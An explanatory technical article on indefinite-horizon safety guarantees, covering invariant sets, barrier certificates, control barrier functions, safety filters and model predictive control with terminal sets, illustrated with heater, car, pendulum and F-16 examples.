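# Safety guarantees without a time limit: invariant sets, barrier functions and supermartingale certificates

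## What is a safety guarantee without a time limit?

A safety guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system will avoid certain bad conditions, or that its probability of entering them is below some number. Engineers use such proofs for aircraft controllers, robots and medical devices, and some researchers want them for advanced AI. Guarantees that involve chance usually have a time limit, such as ten seconds or a thousand steps. Often nothing about the system favours one limit over another.

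Other safety guarantees have no time limit. They rest on a condition about a single step of the system. An engineer checks once that the condition holds for every relevant state, and the guarantee then covers all future steps. The methods come from control theory, probability theory and program verification.

### A heater and its thermostat

The *state* of a system is a description that suffices to predict what may happen next. For a room with an electric heater and a thermostat that acts every ten minutes, the state consists of the room temperature and whether the heater is on. Temperature alone is not enough, because a room at 20 degrees gets warmer with the heater on and cooler with it off. Knowing the room's earlier history would not improve the prediction. Lamport (2009) makes the same point about computers in *Teaching Concurrency*: what a device does next depends on its current state,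 not on the steps it took to get there.

The *policy*, which control theorists call the controller, is the rule that chooses actions. This one switches the heater on below 18 degrees, switches it off above 22, and otherwise leaves it as it is. The *world model* is the mathematical description of how the state changes, given the policy's actions and chance. Suppose that in any weather, a ten-minute step raises the temperature by between zero and one degree if the heater is on, and lowers it by between zero and one degree if the heater is off.

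The owner wants the room between 15 and 25 degrees. The states in that range form the *safe set*, and every other state is unsafe. A *trajectory* is one possible run of the system, written as a sequence of states. For example, the room might start at 20.0 degrees with the heater off, cool to 19.4, 18.7 and 17.9, when the heater comes on, and then warm to 18.6. The *time horizon* is the number of steps, or the length of time, that a guarantee covers.

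We can choose how finely to describe the state. The textbook chapter *Agent Design Space* describes a thermostat with six states (cold, comfortable or hot, each with the heater on or off). These are enough to write down the switching rule, but too few for a proof about 15 and 25 degrees.

### Safe for how long?

An owner might ask for any of three promises about the heater.

- **Safe for T steps.** Starting from a given state, the room stays in the safe set for the next T steps, with at least some stated probability.
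- **Safe until an unknown end.** The room stays safe until the owner replaces the heater, and nobody can name the date.
- **Safe for ever.** The room never leaves the safe set.

The T-step guarantee is the usual one in the technical literature. *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (2023) defines the safety probability for a policy, a safe set, a set of starting states and a horizon H. A footnote adds that H can be the short period over which a controller plans or the long period over which a robot moves, depending on the application. *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* (2025) gives separate definitions for finite and infinite horizons.

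*Agent Design Space* sorts planning agents in much the same way. A doctor with time for one test and one treatment has a finite horizon. A robot bringing coffee to someone has an indefinite horizon, because the number of steps the trip will take isn't known beforehand. The module that keeps a legged robot upright has an infinite horizon. These labels describe how far ahead an agent plans, but a guarantee can cover a much longer time than the plan, and it can also cover a system that does not plan at all, such as the thermostat.

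For the endless promise, Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, use a definition that serves well here. Write S for the safe set and s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on for the states of a trajectory. The system meets the standard, for a tolerance δ, if

P(every one of s₀, s₁, s₂, … lies in S) ≥ 1 − δ.

The complementary number, the probability that the system ever enters an unsafe state from a given start, is the *escape probability*. An upper bound on it covers all three promises. Any trajectory that fails within T steps also fails at some time, so for every T, the probability of failing within T steps is at most the escape probability. The same argument applies to a random end date, even one that depends on how the run is going, as when an owner replaces the heater as soon as the room feels odd.

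The converse also holds if a single δ bounds the probability of failing within T steps for every T. That probability rises towards the escape probability as T grows, so δ bounds the escape probability too. A guarantee with the same δ for every end date is therefore equivalent to a guarantee for all time. The term *indefinite-horizon guarantee* will refer to both, meaning a guarantee that holds however long the system runs. A series of guarantees whose δ rises towards 1 as T grows is not enough.

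### What a short horizon hides

A δ that grows with the number of steps is easy to produce. Suppose the heater's relay, the switch that carries the current, can stick, and count a stuck relay as a failure. Suppose also that the engineer knows only that each ten-minute step is safe with probability at least 0.999999, given that all earlier steps were safe. The chance of surviving two steps is then at least 0.999999², and the chance of surviving T steps is at least 0.999999^T. In general, if the risk per step is at most ε, the chance of surviving T steps is at least (1 − ε)^T, which is close to e^(−εT) for small ε.

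| Steps | Running time | Guaranteed chance of no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 144 | 1 day | 99.986% |
| 52,560 | 1 year | 94.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 19 years | 36.8% |
| 10,000,000 | 190 years | 0.005% |

Nineteen years may be longer than anyone keeps a heater, but a program that acts once a second takes a million steps in under twelve days.

Now suppose a regulator requires a 99 percent chance of no failure but lets the manufacturer choose the horizon. The heater passes with a horizon of 69 days and fails with one of 70, although the relay is the same. A designer can therefore make a system look safe by choosing a short T. Issuing a new one-day guarantee each morning does not help, because the daily probabilities multiply, and over 19 years their product is the same 37 percent.

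That 37 percent is a lower bound on the chance of surviving a million steps. The relay may never fail, or its risk may halve with every step, which keeps the total risk over all time below two in a million. Both cases satisfy the same constant per-step bound as a relay that carries a one-in-a-million risk at every step for ever. The 37 percent also depends on the phrase "given that everything has gone well so far". Without it, all the failures could fall in different runs, and the guaranteed chance of surviving a million steps would be zero.

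The same arithmetic applies to long chains of calls to a language model. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between pegs, as a task where one wrong move ruins the result. With twenty disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. They note that a system with a 1 percent error rate per move should fail after about 100 moves. They completed the puzzle without an error by giving each move to a separate call and sampling answers until one led the others by k votes.

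Under their formula, if a single vote is right with probability p and only one wrong answer competes with the right one, a move chosen by a margin of k votes is right with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). With p = 0.99 and k = 3, the error rate drops to about one in a million, which leaves a 34 percent chance of a run without errors. Raising k to 4 lifts that chance to 99 percent, but over a billion moves the same margin leaves only about 0.003 percent. For any fixed error rate above zero, the chance of an error-free run approaches zero as the number of moves grows.

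### Induction in place of a countdown

We can prove a safety guarantee without a time limit by mathematical induction, the school method for proving a statement about every whole number. We show that the statement holds at the start and that whenever it holds at one step, it holds at the next. It then holds at every step.

Go back to the heater with a relay that never sticks. The room starts at 20 degrees, which is safe. Now take any safe temperature and look one step ahead:

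- Between 15 and 18 degrees the heater is on, so the next reading lies between 15 and 19.
- Between 18 and 22 the heater may be on or off, and the next reading lies between 17 and 23.
- Between 22 and 25 the heater is off, so the next reading lies between 21 and 25.

Every case ends inside the safe set, so the room stays between 15 and 25 degrees after any number of steps, and the argument does not depend on T. The check runs once over the relevant states, here all the temperatures from 15 to 25 degrees, and does not follow the room through time. A simulation would have to go step by step through every possible sequence of weather, and would still cover only the steps it simulated.

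Computer scientists have long used this method on programs. Lamport credits it to Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare, and calls a statement an inductive invariant if it is true in every starting state and every possible step keeps it true. Bradley calls the two checks initiation and consecution in *Understanding IC3*, a paper on an algorithm that searches for inductive invariants automatically. He contrasts them with bounded model checking, which unrolls a program's steps from the start to look for an error. Bounded model checking is good at finding bugs, but in practice it often cannot show that there are none.

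Induction can fail to prove a true claim. Bradley's example is a program with two numbers, x and y, that both start at 1. At each step x goes up by 1 and y goes up by the old value of x, so y runs 1, 2, 4, 7 and so on, and never drops below 1. Yet the claim "y is at least 1" fails the one-step check, because from x = −1 and y = 1 the next y is 0. The program never reaches that state, but the check covers every state that fits the claim.

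The solution is to prove a stronger statement by adding "x is at least 0", which holds at the start and which each step preserves. The two statements then pass together. Much of the work in this field is finding the extra statement.

Randomness makes safety without a time limit harder to guarantee. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2021) explain in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificate for Long-term Safety* that in a system without randomness, a controller can keep the state safe at all times by looking only at the immediate future. If random disturbances have no upper limit, the state has a small probability of jumping out of the safe set at every moment, and those probabilities accumulate. A one-step condition for such a system therefore has to limit the total risk over all steps. Supermartingales, random quantities whose expected next value is never above their present value, are used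 to do this.

### Certificates

A *certificate* is a mathematical object, usually a function of the state, that proves the safety claim if it meets certain checkable conditions. For the heater, we can use h = 5 − |temperature − 20|, which is zero or more exactly when the room is between 15 and 25 degrees. h must not be negative at the start, and no step may take it from non-negative to negative. Anyone who accepts the world model and confirms these two conditions must accept the safety claim, even if they distrust the person who proposed h.

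In *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) explain why this division of labour is useful. One of their examples is a program that decides whether two colours are enough to colour the points of a network so that every link joins points of different colours. If the program answers only "yes" or "no", the user has to trust that a bug has not made the answer wrong. If it gives the colouring with a "yes", the user can confirm the answer by checking each link once. With a "no", it can give a closed loop of odd length, around which two colours cannot alternate. The user need not know how the program found the loop, or why one must exist whenever two colours are not enough. They also note that checkers are usually much simpler than the programs they check, and so are easier to prove correct.

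Finding a safety certificate can be much harder than checking one. Checking means testing one candidate against a fixed list of conditions, but a search has endless candidates to choose from. We learn little when a candidate fails, because the system may be unsafe or the candidate may just be a poor choice, as "y is at least 1" was. Checking is also difficult when the conditions must hold over a continuum of states, because nobody can list the states one by one. The heater needed only three cases because its policy and world model are so simple.

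### The setting in AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the research programme in which this question arises most directly for AI. The programme aims to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees, each built from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. For each state and action, it gives a probability distribution over what comes next, or a set of distributions where the modeller is unsure. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. It assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pairing of a policy with a world model. The verifier computes or bounds that number and supplies evidence that others can audit, ideally a proof. The AI itself can remain a black box, provided the verifier can establish the result.

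The heater is a small example with all three components, and the paper also relies on checking being easier than finding. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the search for a provably safe algorithm to finding a needle in a haystack, whereas a few hundred lines of human-written code can check the proof. They also use the survival arithmetic, arguing that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a guarantee over n steps deserves a confidence of (1 − ε)^n. Some of their proposals therefore keep a time limit.

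A heater's state can be written on one line, and few people would dispute its world model. Neither is true of a language model in conversation or an AI agent with access to a company's computers. Can a condition on each step keep such a system safe for as long as it runs? If so, does anyone still have to choose a time horizon?

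## How can a one-step check show that a system never leaves a safe set?

The one-step check on the heater proved that its safe set is an *invariant set*, meaning that once the room's temperature is between 15 and 25 degrees, it stays in that range. The heater's policy was fixed, but if the policy has not yet been chosen, a set is *controlled invariant* when at least one policy makes it invariant using only actions the system can physically take. A set is *robustly invariant* if the system stays inside it under every disturbance within a stated range. The heater's temperature range is robustly invariant because the check allowed for any weather.

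*Set Invariance and Constrained Control* explains that a system with bounded disturbances can meet its constraints for all time if and only if its state lies in a robust controlled invariant set.

### A safe set that is not invariant

Suppose a car is driving straight towards a wall, and every state in which it has not hit the wall counts as safe. The car is 20 metres away, moving at 30 metres per second, and can brake at no more than 8 metres per second squared. This state is safe, but the car will hit the wall within about three quarters of a second whatever the driver does. The safe set is therefore not even controlled invariant.

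To get a guarantee, we need a smaller set inside the safe set. A car at speed v with maximum braking a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, which is 56 metres here. If d is the distance to the wall, the smaller set contains the states with d ≥ v²/(2a). Under full braking, the distance to the wall and the stopping distance both shrink at rate v, so the gap between them stays constant until the car stops. A car that starts in the smaller set can therefore stay in it forever, but any car outside it will hit the wall even under full braking.

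Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) generalise this reasoning in *Control Barrier Functions*. They define h at each state as the smallest safety margin the system would ever have if it followed a chosen evasive manoeuvre from that state onwards. Under mild conditions, the states with h ≥ 0 form a controlled invariant set inside the safe set. For the car, with full braking as the manoeuvre, h = d − v²/(2a).

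A gentler manoeuvre gives a smaller set. If the car brakes at half strength, it must start braking 112 metres from the wall, and the guarantee excludes many states from which full braking would have stopped it in time.

### Nagumo's condition and barrier certificates

The heater example advances in ten-minute steps, but a car moves continuously and has no "next state", so the one-step check becomes a check on rates of change. Control theorists write x for the state, u for the action, and a dot over a quantity for its rate of change. For example, ḣ is how fast h rises or falls as the system moves.

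Mitio Nagumo found the basic condition for invariance in the 1940s. Suppose a smooth function h is zero or positive inside a set and negative outside it. A continuous path can leave the set only through the boundary, where h = 0. The set is invariant exactly when ḣ, the rate of change of h along the system's motion, is at least zero at every point of the boundary, so that the motion there points inwards or along the boundary.

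The theorem requires the motion to be regular enough that each starting state has only one future, and h to have a non-zero slope on the boundary. The slope matters because without it the check can pass when the system is unsafe. For example, suppose a point moves right at constant speed, ẋ = 1, and the set x ≤ 0 is described by h = −x³. Then ḣ = −3x², which is zero at the boundary, so the check passes even though the point crosses the boundary. With h = −x, which has a non-zero slope there, the check correctly fails.

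Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, built a certificate on the same idea. They consider a system with a given set of starting states, a set of unsafe states and disturbances from a known range. A *barrier certificate* is a function B of the state with three properties:

- B is positive at every unsafe state.
- B is zero or negative at every starting state.
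- Wherever B = 0, its rate of change is zero or negative, for every disturbance in the range.

Along a trajectory, B starts at or below zero and cannot rise through zero, so it never becomes positive. B is positive at every unsafe state, so the trajectory never reaches any of them. This proof does not require solving the equations of motion or computing which states the system can reach.

The cubic example, with B = x³, is also a counterexample to this version unless we add the condition on the slope. Prajna and Jadbabaie give a stricter version that excludes the cubic by not allowing B to increase anywhere. The stricter version rules out some valid certificates, but it makes the search easier. Any weighted average of two functions that meet its conditions also meets them, so engineers can use convex optimisation, a family of methods that do not get stuck at a second-best answer.

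Their method also covers *hybrid* systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches. For example, a thermostat modelled in continuous time would have one function for "heater on" and another for "heater off". An extra condition requires that a switch never takes the certificate from zero or below to a positive value.

### Control barrier functions

A barrier certificate can show that a finished policy is safe. A *control barrier function* tells us which actions are safe, so it can help to build a policy or to correct one. The function h is non-negative on the set we want to make invariant, which is the safe set itself or a smaller set inside it. In the simplest form of the definition, every state must offer at least one available action u for which

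ḣ ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. Any sufficiently smooth policy that always picks such an action keeps the system in the set. The reason is that h can then fall no faster than in exponential decay. If h starts at h₀, then after t seconds it is at least h₀e^(−αt), which gets ever smaller but never reaches zero.

Nagumo's condition applies only at the boundary, but a condition inside the set is useful too. Without one, a policy can approach the boundary at full speed and must then change its action abruptly. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) point out in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* that such a policy is discontinuous and may chatter, switching rapidly back and forth at the boundary. Some earlier methods required ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere, which is too restrictive because a car under that rule could never reduce its margin from the wall, even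 with a kilometre to spare.

The term −αh is a compromise between these rules. Far from the boundary, h is large and may fall quickly, but the permitted rate of decrease shrinks to zero as the system approaches the boundary. Outside the set, h is negative, so the condition forces h to rise, and a system that noise has pushed out moves back towards the set.

This extra condition usually excludes no invariant sets. In the 2016 paper, Ames and colleagues let any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at zero replace α times h. They prove that for any closed, bounded invariant set, some function of this kind satisfies the condition. The result can fail for unbounded sets. In their counterexample, ḣ = x₁h + 1, where x₁ is one coordinate of the state. On the boundary, h = 0 and ḣ = 1, so the set is invariant, but at any fixed h above zero, ḣ has no lower bound as x₁ decreases.

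For systems that move in steps, the condition compares two successive values:

h(next state) ≥ (1 − β) h(present state), with β between 0 and 1.

If h starts non-negative, it stays non-negative. With β = 1, the condition reduces to checking that the next state is in the set. Checking only the boundary would not be enough, because the system can jump out of the set in one step without landing on the boundary. *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* uses a robust version, in which the inequality must hold for every disturbance within the assumed bound.

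The heater passes with h = 5 − |temperature − 20| and β = 1/3. Its worst cases are a room at 18 degrees with the heater off and a room at 22 degrees with the heater on. In either case, one step can lower h from 3 to 2.

### The safety filter

A *safety filter* sits between the policy and the machine. It passes on any proposed action that meets the condition and replaces any other with the nearest action that does.

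Suppose a policy directly sets the velocity u of a point on a line, so ẋ = u, and the point must not go beyond x = 1. Let h = 1 − x and α = 2. Then ḣ = −u, and the condition ḣ ≥ −αh becomes u ≤ 2(1 − x), a velocity limit that depends on position. At x = 0.9 the limit is 0.2, so the filter leaves a proposed velocity of 0.1 or −3 unchanged but reduces a proposed velocity of 1 to 0.2.

| Position x | Highest permitted u, α = 2 | Highest permitted u, α = 20 |
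|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | −0.2 | −2 |

Suppose the point starts at 0 and the policy always commands a speed of 1. With α = 2, the filter leaves that speed unchanged until x = 0.5. It then slows the point more and more, so the point passes 0.9 about 0.8 seconds after passing 0.5 and never reaches 1.

With several controls, such as steering and braking, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the action that satisfies ḣ ≥ −αh and has the smallest squared distance from the proposed action. In many mechanical systems the action enters the equations of motion linearly, which makes this problem a *quadratic program*, a type that computers solve very quickly. According to Ames and colleagues, by 2016 engineers had run controllers based on quadratic programs 200 to 1,000 times a second on a human-sized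 walking robot and on scale cars. In discrete time the next value of h can depend on the action in a more complicated way, so the optimisation may be harder.

The proof concerns only the action the filter outputs, so the policy can be a person, a neural network or a program that nobody understands. For machines that use language models, *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) favours a similar division, in which the model adjusts goals slowly while a fast, certified controller acts. The filtered actions must still vary smoothly enough for the proof to hold. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) gives conditions under which they do.

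A filter can keep a system safe but stop it from reaching its goal. If the goal in the example is x = 2, the point will keep approaching 1 and never reach 2. *Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)* (2026) lists subtler side effects that researchers have found, including new resting points where the system gets stuck, endless cycles and trajectories that run off to infinity. For one class of linear systems, it proposes designing a policy that is already safe and reaches its target, so the filter never has to act.

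### Limited actions and delayed effects

The guarantee depends on a safe action being available at every state in the set. If no available action satisfies the condition, the optimisation has no solution. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, says that a working filter also needs a fallback for when the optimisation fails, and recent state estimates with justified error bounds.

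Limits on force, speed or steering often make a set fail the one-step check. The standard remedy is to shrink the set until a known manoeuvre keeps the system safe from everywhere inside it. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues did this on a modified F-16 fighter jet in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), using a 180-degree turn at constant altitude as the backup manoeuvre. While the pilot flies, the computer predicts the next T seconds as if the turn began now. It computes the smallest safety margin over that time and checks that the turn ends in a backup set, where the design assumes the manoeuvre can keep the aircraft for ever. The prediction covers only T seconds, but the guarantee has no time limit because of the backup set. Predictive controllers use terminal sets for the same purpose.

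This filter mixes the pilot's command with the backup command instead of solving an optimisation problem. The backup's share grows as the margin shrinks and reaches 100 percent at the boundary. In September 2024 the team flew fourteen test scenarios in five flights, and in several of them the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. The aircraft stayed above its altitude floor, below its ceiling and out of forbidden airspace. The drawbacks of the safety margin were that the filter began to intervene relatively far from the altitude floor and that the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against the limit.

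Another difficulty is that an action may not affect h straight away. In the example with the point, u changed h immediately. If h is a car's distance d from the wall, then ḣ = −v whatever the driver does with the pedals at that instant, because the pedals affect the distance only by first changing the speed. Engineers say that h has *relative degree* two here, because the action appears only after we differentiate h twice. The condition −v ≥ −αd contains no action, so a filter can't enforce it by changing the action at that instant.

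*Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (Garg, Usevitch and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual remedy, a *higher-order* control barrier function, which treats the condition on ḣ as a new quantity to keep non-negative. For the car, let ψ = α₁d − v and require ψ̇ ≥ −α₂ψ, which does contain the acceleration. If ψ and d both start non-negative, both stay non-negative. Keeping ψ non-negative limits the car's speed in proportion to its distance from the wall. Higher relative degrees require more of these quantities, and *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) notes that in discrete time, constraints with different relative degrees each need separate treatment.

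The remedy can require actions beyond the system's limits. With α₁ = 1 per second, the rule allows a car to travel at 30 metres per second when it is 30 metres from the wall. It then requires braking at 30 metres per second squared, nearly four times the brakes' maximum of 8. If 30 is the car's top speed, lowering α₁ to 8/30 keeps the required braking within that maximum. But a car at top speed must then stay 112 metres from the wall, twice its true stopping distance. The function d − v²/(2a) avoids this extra distance. It already contains the speed, so the action appears after one differentiation, and full braking is enough at its boundary.

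In 2016, Ames and colleagues called the combination of high relative degree and limited actions an open question. Garg and colleagues have since given constructions that handle both, but finding a valid barrier function for an arbitrary system remains difficult.

### Gaps between checks and larger disturbances

The condition ḣ ≥ −αh should hold at every instant, but a computer checks it at intervals and keeps the action fixed in between. Suppose the filter in the worked example acts every 0.6 seconds. At x = 0.9 it permits a speed of 0.2, so by the next check the point has travelled 0.12 and is at 1.02, beyond the limit. The longest safe interval in this example is 1/α, which is 0.5 seconds for this filter and 0.05 seconds for the one with α = 20.

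For more complicated systems, engineers can add a margin that covers the largest possible change in h between checks. They can also have the software look ahead, as in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*. The software samples the state and computes whether the current controller could take the system outside its recoverable region before the next decision. If it could, a simpler and safer controller takes over. The calculation is conservative, so it sometimes triggers an unnecessary takeover.

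Disturbances also require a margin. Suppose wind can push the point in the example, so that ẋ = u + w, and the engineer assumes w is never above 0.1. The filter must allow for the worst case, w = 0.1, so the speed limit becomes 2(1 − x) − 0.1. At x = 0.9, the limit drops from 0.2 to 0.1, even when there is no wind.

If the wind actually blows steadily at 0.3, the guarantee fails, and a policy that keeps pushing forwards ends up at x = 1.1. The overshoot is limited because the filter pushes back harder the further the point strays. It equals the unexpected part of the wind, 0.2, divided by α. A larger α would reduce the overshoot but require more frequent checks.

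An error in the world model has much the same effect. In the F-16 tests, the filter capped the commanded g-force, but the measured g-force still exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g. Singletary and colleagues attribute this to their simplified model of the aircraft's actuators, and suggest a wider margin or a more detailed model. Either would work only if the remaining error has a known upper bound.

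## How can a controller that plans a few steps ahead stay safe for ever?

With a control barrier function, a controller only has to check its next action. Many controllers instead plan a short way ahead, using a method called *model predictive control*. At each step, the controller uses the world model to find the best sequence of N actions that keeps every predicted state safe. It carries out the first action, observes the new state and plans N steps again. *Nominal Model Predictive Control* (Grüne, 2013) dates the idea to 1963. The method first succeeded in the 1970s in chemical plants, where processes were slow enough for the computers of the time.

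Each plan covers only N steps, so the method does not by itself guarantee anything about later ones.

### A plan that ends too soon

Suppose a car approaching a stop line is safe as long as it hasn't crossed the line. In each one-second step, the controller can raise the speed by 2 metres per second, lower it by 2 or hold it, and the car then travels at the new speed. Its top speed is 6 metres per second. Full braking from there gives speeds of 4, 2 and 0, so the car needs three steps to stop and covers 4 + 2 + 0 = 6 metres.

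The controller drives as fast as its plan allows. It plans two steps ahead (N = 2) and requires only that the car does not cross the line within those steps. The car starts 16 metres from the line at 6 metres per second.

1. The controller plans speeds of 6 and 6, which use 12 of the 16 metres. It carries out the first, and 10 metres remain.
2. It plans speeds of 6 and 4, which use exactly 10 metres. It carries out the first, and 4 metres remain.
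3. Even full braking now covers 6 metres in two steps, so no valid plan exists. The car stops 2 metres past the line.

Both plans were safe for their full two steps. At 10 metres the car could still have stopped with 4 metres to spare. But the second plan ended with the car at the line, moving at 4 metres per second, and the controller did not check what would happen after that.

### The terminal set

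The remedy is to make every plan end in a *terminal set*, an invariant set inside the safe set, with a policy that keeps the system there. For the car, the terminal set can be the states in which it is at rest at or before the line, and the policy is to stay at rest. The car can do this for ever, so this is a *safe stop*. Halting might do the same for a software agent.

If the controller has one valid plan at the start, it will now have a valid plan at every later step. Engineers call this property *recursive feasibility*. The proof builds each new plan out of the old one, assuming for now that the world model is exact:

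1. The controller has a valid plan of N actions. Every state along it is safe, and the last one is in the terminal set.
2. The controller carries out the first action, and the system moves to the first predicted state.
3. Drop that action from the plan. The other N − 1 actions lead from the new state to the same last state as before, through the same safe states.
4. Append the action that the terminal set's policy takes in that last state. The set is invariant, so this action leads to another state in the set.
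5. The result is a valid plan of N actions from the new state.

The same steps apply to the new plan, and so on by induction. The controller can look for a better plan, because it can always fall back on this one.

With N = 4, the car's first plan is 6, 4, 2, 0, which uses 12 of the 16 metres. After the first step, 10 metres remain, and dropping the 6 and appending a 0 gives 4, 2, 0, 0. The controller finds a faster plan, 4, 4, 2, 0, which uses all 10 metres and still ends at rest.

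The standard source for this framework is the survey *Constrained model predictive control*, by Mayne, Rawlings and colleagues (2000). It also covers how to make the system reach its target, since a car could stay safe by never moving. The controller adds a terminal cost to each plan to account for the cost after the plan ends. From every state in the terminal set, some action must keep the system in the set and reduce the terminal cost by at least the cost of taking that action. The cost of the best plan then falls at every step until the system reaches its target.

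### What the horizon decides

The table shows how different controllers drive the car from the same start, 16 metres away at 6 metres per second.

| Controller | Speeds, step by step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| N = 2, no end condition | 6, 6, 4, 2, 0 | Stops 2 metres past the line |
| N = 2, must end at rest | None | No valid plan at this speed |
| N = 3, must end at rest | 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 0 | Stops at the line |
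| N = 4, must end at rest | 6, 4, 4, 2, 0 | Stops at the line |
| N = 1, must end with room to brake | 6, 4, 4, 2, 0 | Stops at the line |

If plans must end at rest and N = 2, the car must never exceed 4 metres per second, because it cannot stop from a higher speed in two steps. The controller itself will never choose a speed above 2, since only one step remains after the first to bring the car to rest. With N = 3 it can choose 4, and with N = 4 it can use the top speed of 6. A longer horizon lets the car drive faster, but every controller that starts with a valid plan and a terminal set is safe for ever, whatever the value of N.

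In the last row, the terminal set contains every state from which the car can still stop in time. With this much larger set, planning one step ahead now gives the same drive as planning four. Brunner, Lazar and Allgöwer, in *Stabilizing Linear Model Predictive Control*, state the general rule that a large terminal set makes many starting states feasible without a long horizon. In simulations, *A Unified Framework for Robust Data-Driven Model Predictive Control with Terminal Ingredients* (2026) found that enlarging the terminal set from a single point noticeably reduced the largest control action the system needed.

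A controller can also be safe without a terminal set if it looks far enough ahead. With N = 3, the car never crosses the line even without one. After each step, the controller still has two steps of its old plan, and any car that can avoid the line for two steps can avoid it for a third, because it can stop by then. In general, a controller with horizon N never gets stuck if every state with a valid plan of N − 1 steps also has one of N steps. Grüne discusses such a condition and warns that it is hard to verify. Kerrigan's thesis, *Robust constraint satisfaction* (2000), derives a necessary and sufficient test for whether a given controller stays feasible under disturbances. For controllers that plan directly from recorded data, *Feasibility certificates for DeePC* (2026) constructs the region where planning without a terminal set keeps succeeding.

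### Backup plans for a learned policy

The same argument can protect a system from a policy that plans badly or not at all. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) does this with a *predictive safety filter*. A learned policy proposes an action, and the filter looks for an N-step backup plan that ends in the terminal set and whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one. If the proposed action can begin such a plan, the filter passes it on unchanged. The filter searches for a new backup plan at every step, whereas the F-16 filter always relied on the same turn.

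Their terminal set need not be invariant. Its policy must keep the system safe for ever, but may let it leave the set. Appending a step to the old plan can therefore fail, because the extended plan might end outside the set. If the filter finds no plan of N steps, it looks for one of N − 1 steps, which must exist because the rest of the old plan qualifies. It shortens the horizon again after each further failure, and if the horizon reaches zero, the filter switches to the terminal set's policy.

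Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter on a simulated pendulum. The learning policy had to swing it from hanging, at 0 degrees, to upright, at 180, without passing 185. Each plan was 20 steps long. The terminal set contained slow movements within 30 degrees of hanging, where the pendulum needs no control. After eight practice runs, lasting about 30 seconds altogether, the policy had swung the pendulum up without breaking a limit. The filter intervened less often as its model improved. The same policy broke the limits when it ran without the filter.

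### Errors with a known bound

The proof of recursive feasibility relied on the system arriving exactly where the model predicts. Suppose the car may travel up to half a metre further than predicted in any step in which it moves. Braking from 6 metres per second involves two such steps, at speeds 4 and 2, so the controller must now allow 7 metres instead of 6. After the first braking step, at least 7 − 4 − 0.5 = 2.5 metres remain. The rest of the plan needs 2.5 metres, 2 for its one moving step and 0.5 for the possible error in that step. The plan is still valid after dropping its first action, because the half metre set aside for that action covers any error in it.

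Robust predictive control applies this idea to other systems. The states that the system might reach form a *tube* around the planned trajectory. The whole tube must stay in the safe set and end in the terminal set, which must be robustly invariant.

The tube widens along the plan because errors accumulate, although feedback can partly correct them. In Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter, the constraints at step i of the plan shrink by a fraction ε(1 − rⁱ)/(1 − r), where ε is the margin for one step's error and r, between 0 and 1, reflects how much of a deviation remains after one step of feedback. The pendulum example used ε = 0.02 and r ≈ 0.995, so the constraints shrank by 38 percent at step 20. With the same numbers, a 58-step plan would have no permitted states at its last step. A longer horizon can therefore leave the controller with fewer options when the model is uncertain.

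*Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) warns that margins can grow with the horizon in its method too. The method replaces the planner with a neural network that imitates it, and relies on the planner's robustness by treating the difference between their actions as a disturbance. If that difference stays below a certified limit, the set of states with a valid plan remains invariant.

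Errors above the assumed bound can leave the filter without any plan. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) handles this case by adding a second planning problem, which always has a solution because it penalises constraint violations instead of forbidding them. Under the paper's assumptions, the resulting plans bring the system back towards the states where the original filter works.

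### Terminal sets for learned and high-dimensional models

The car has an obvious terminal set, but many systems do not. *Data-driven Acceleration of MPC with Guarantees* (2025) points out that computing such sets for general nonlinear systems is itself a hard problem.

Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility*, compute controlled invariant sets for neural-network world models. Their algorithm divides the safe set into small boxes. It removes every box for which it finds no single action that sends the whole box into the remaining set, and repeats this until it removes nothing more. Any boxes left form a controlled invariant set. Li and colleagues also prove that it is enough to require the first predicted state to lie in this set, so the rest of the plan serves only to improve performance.

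Li and colleagues demonstrated the method on a car keeping to its lane, with two state variables and a network of twelve hidden neurons. The algorithm started with 32 × 32 = 1,024 boxes and finished in 27 rounds. The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so a drone with twelve state variables would need 32¹² boxes, about a billion billion, at the same resolution. The guarantee also applies only to the network, not to the vehicle it models, and they leave the mismatch between the two to future work.

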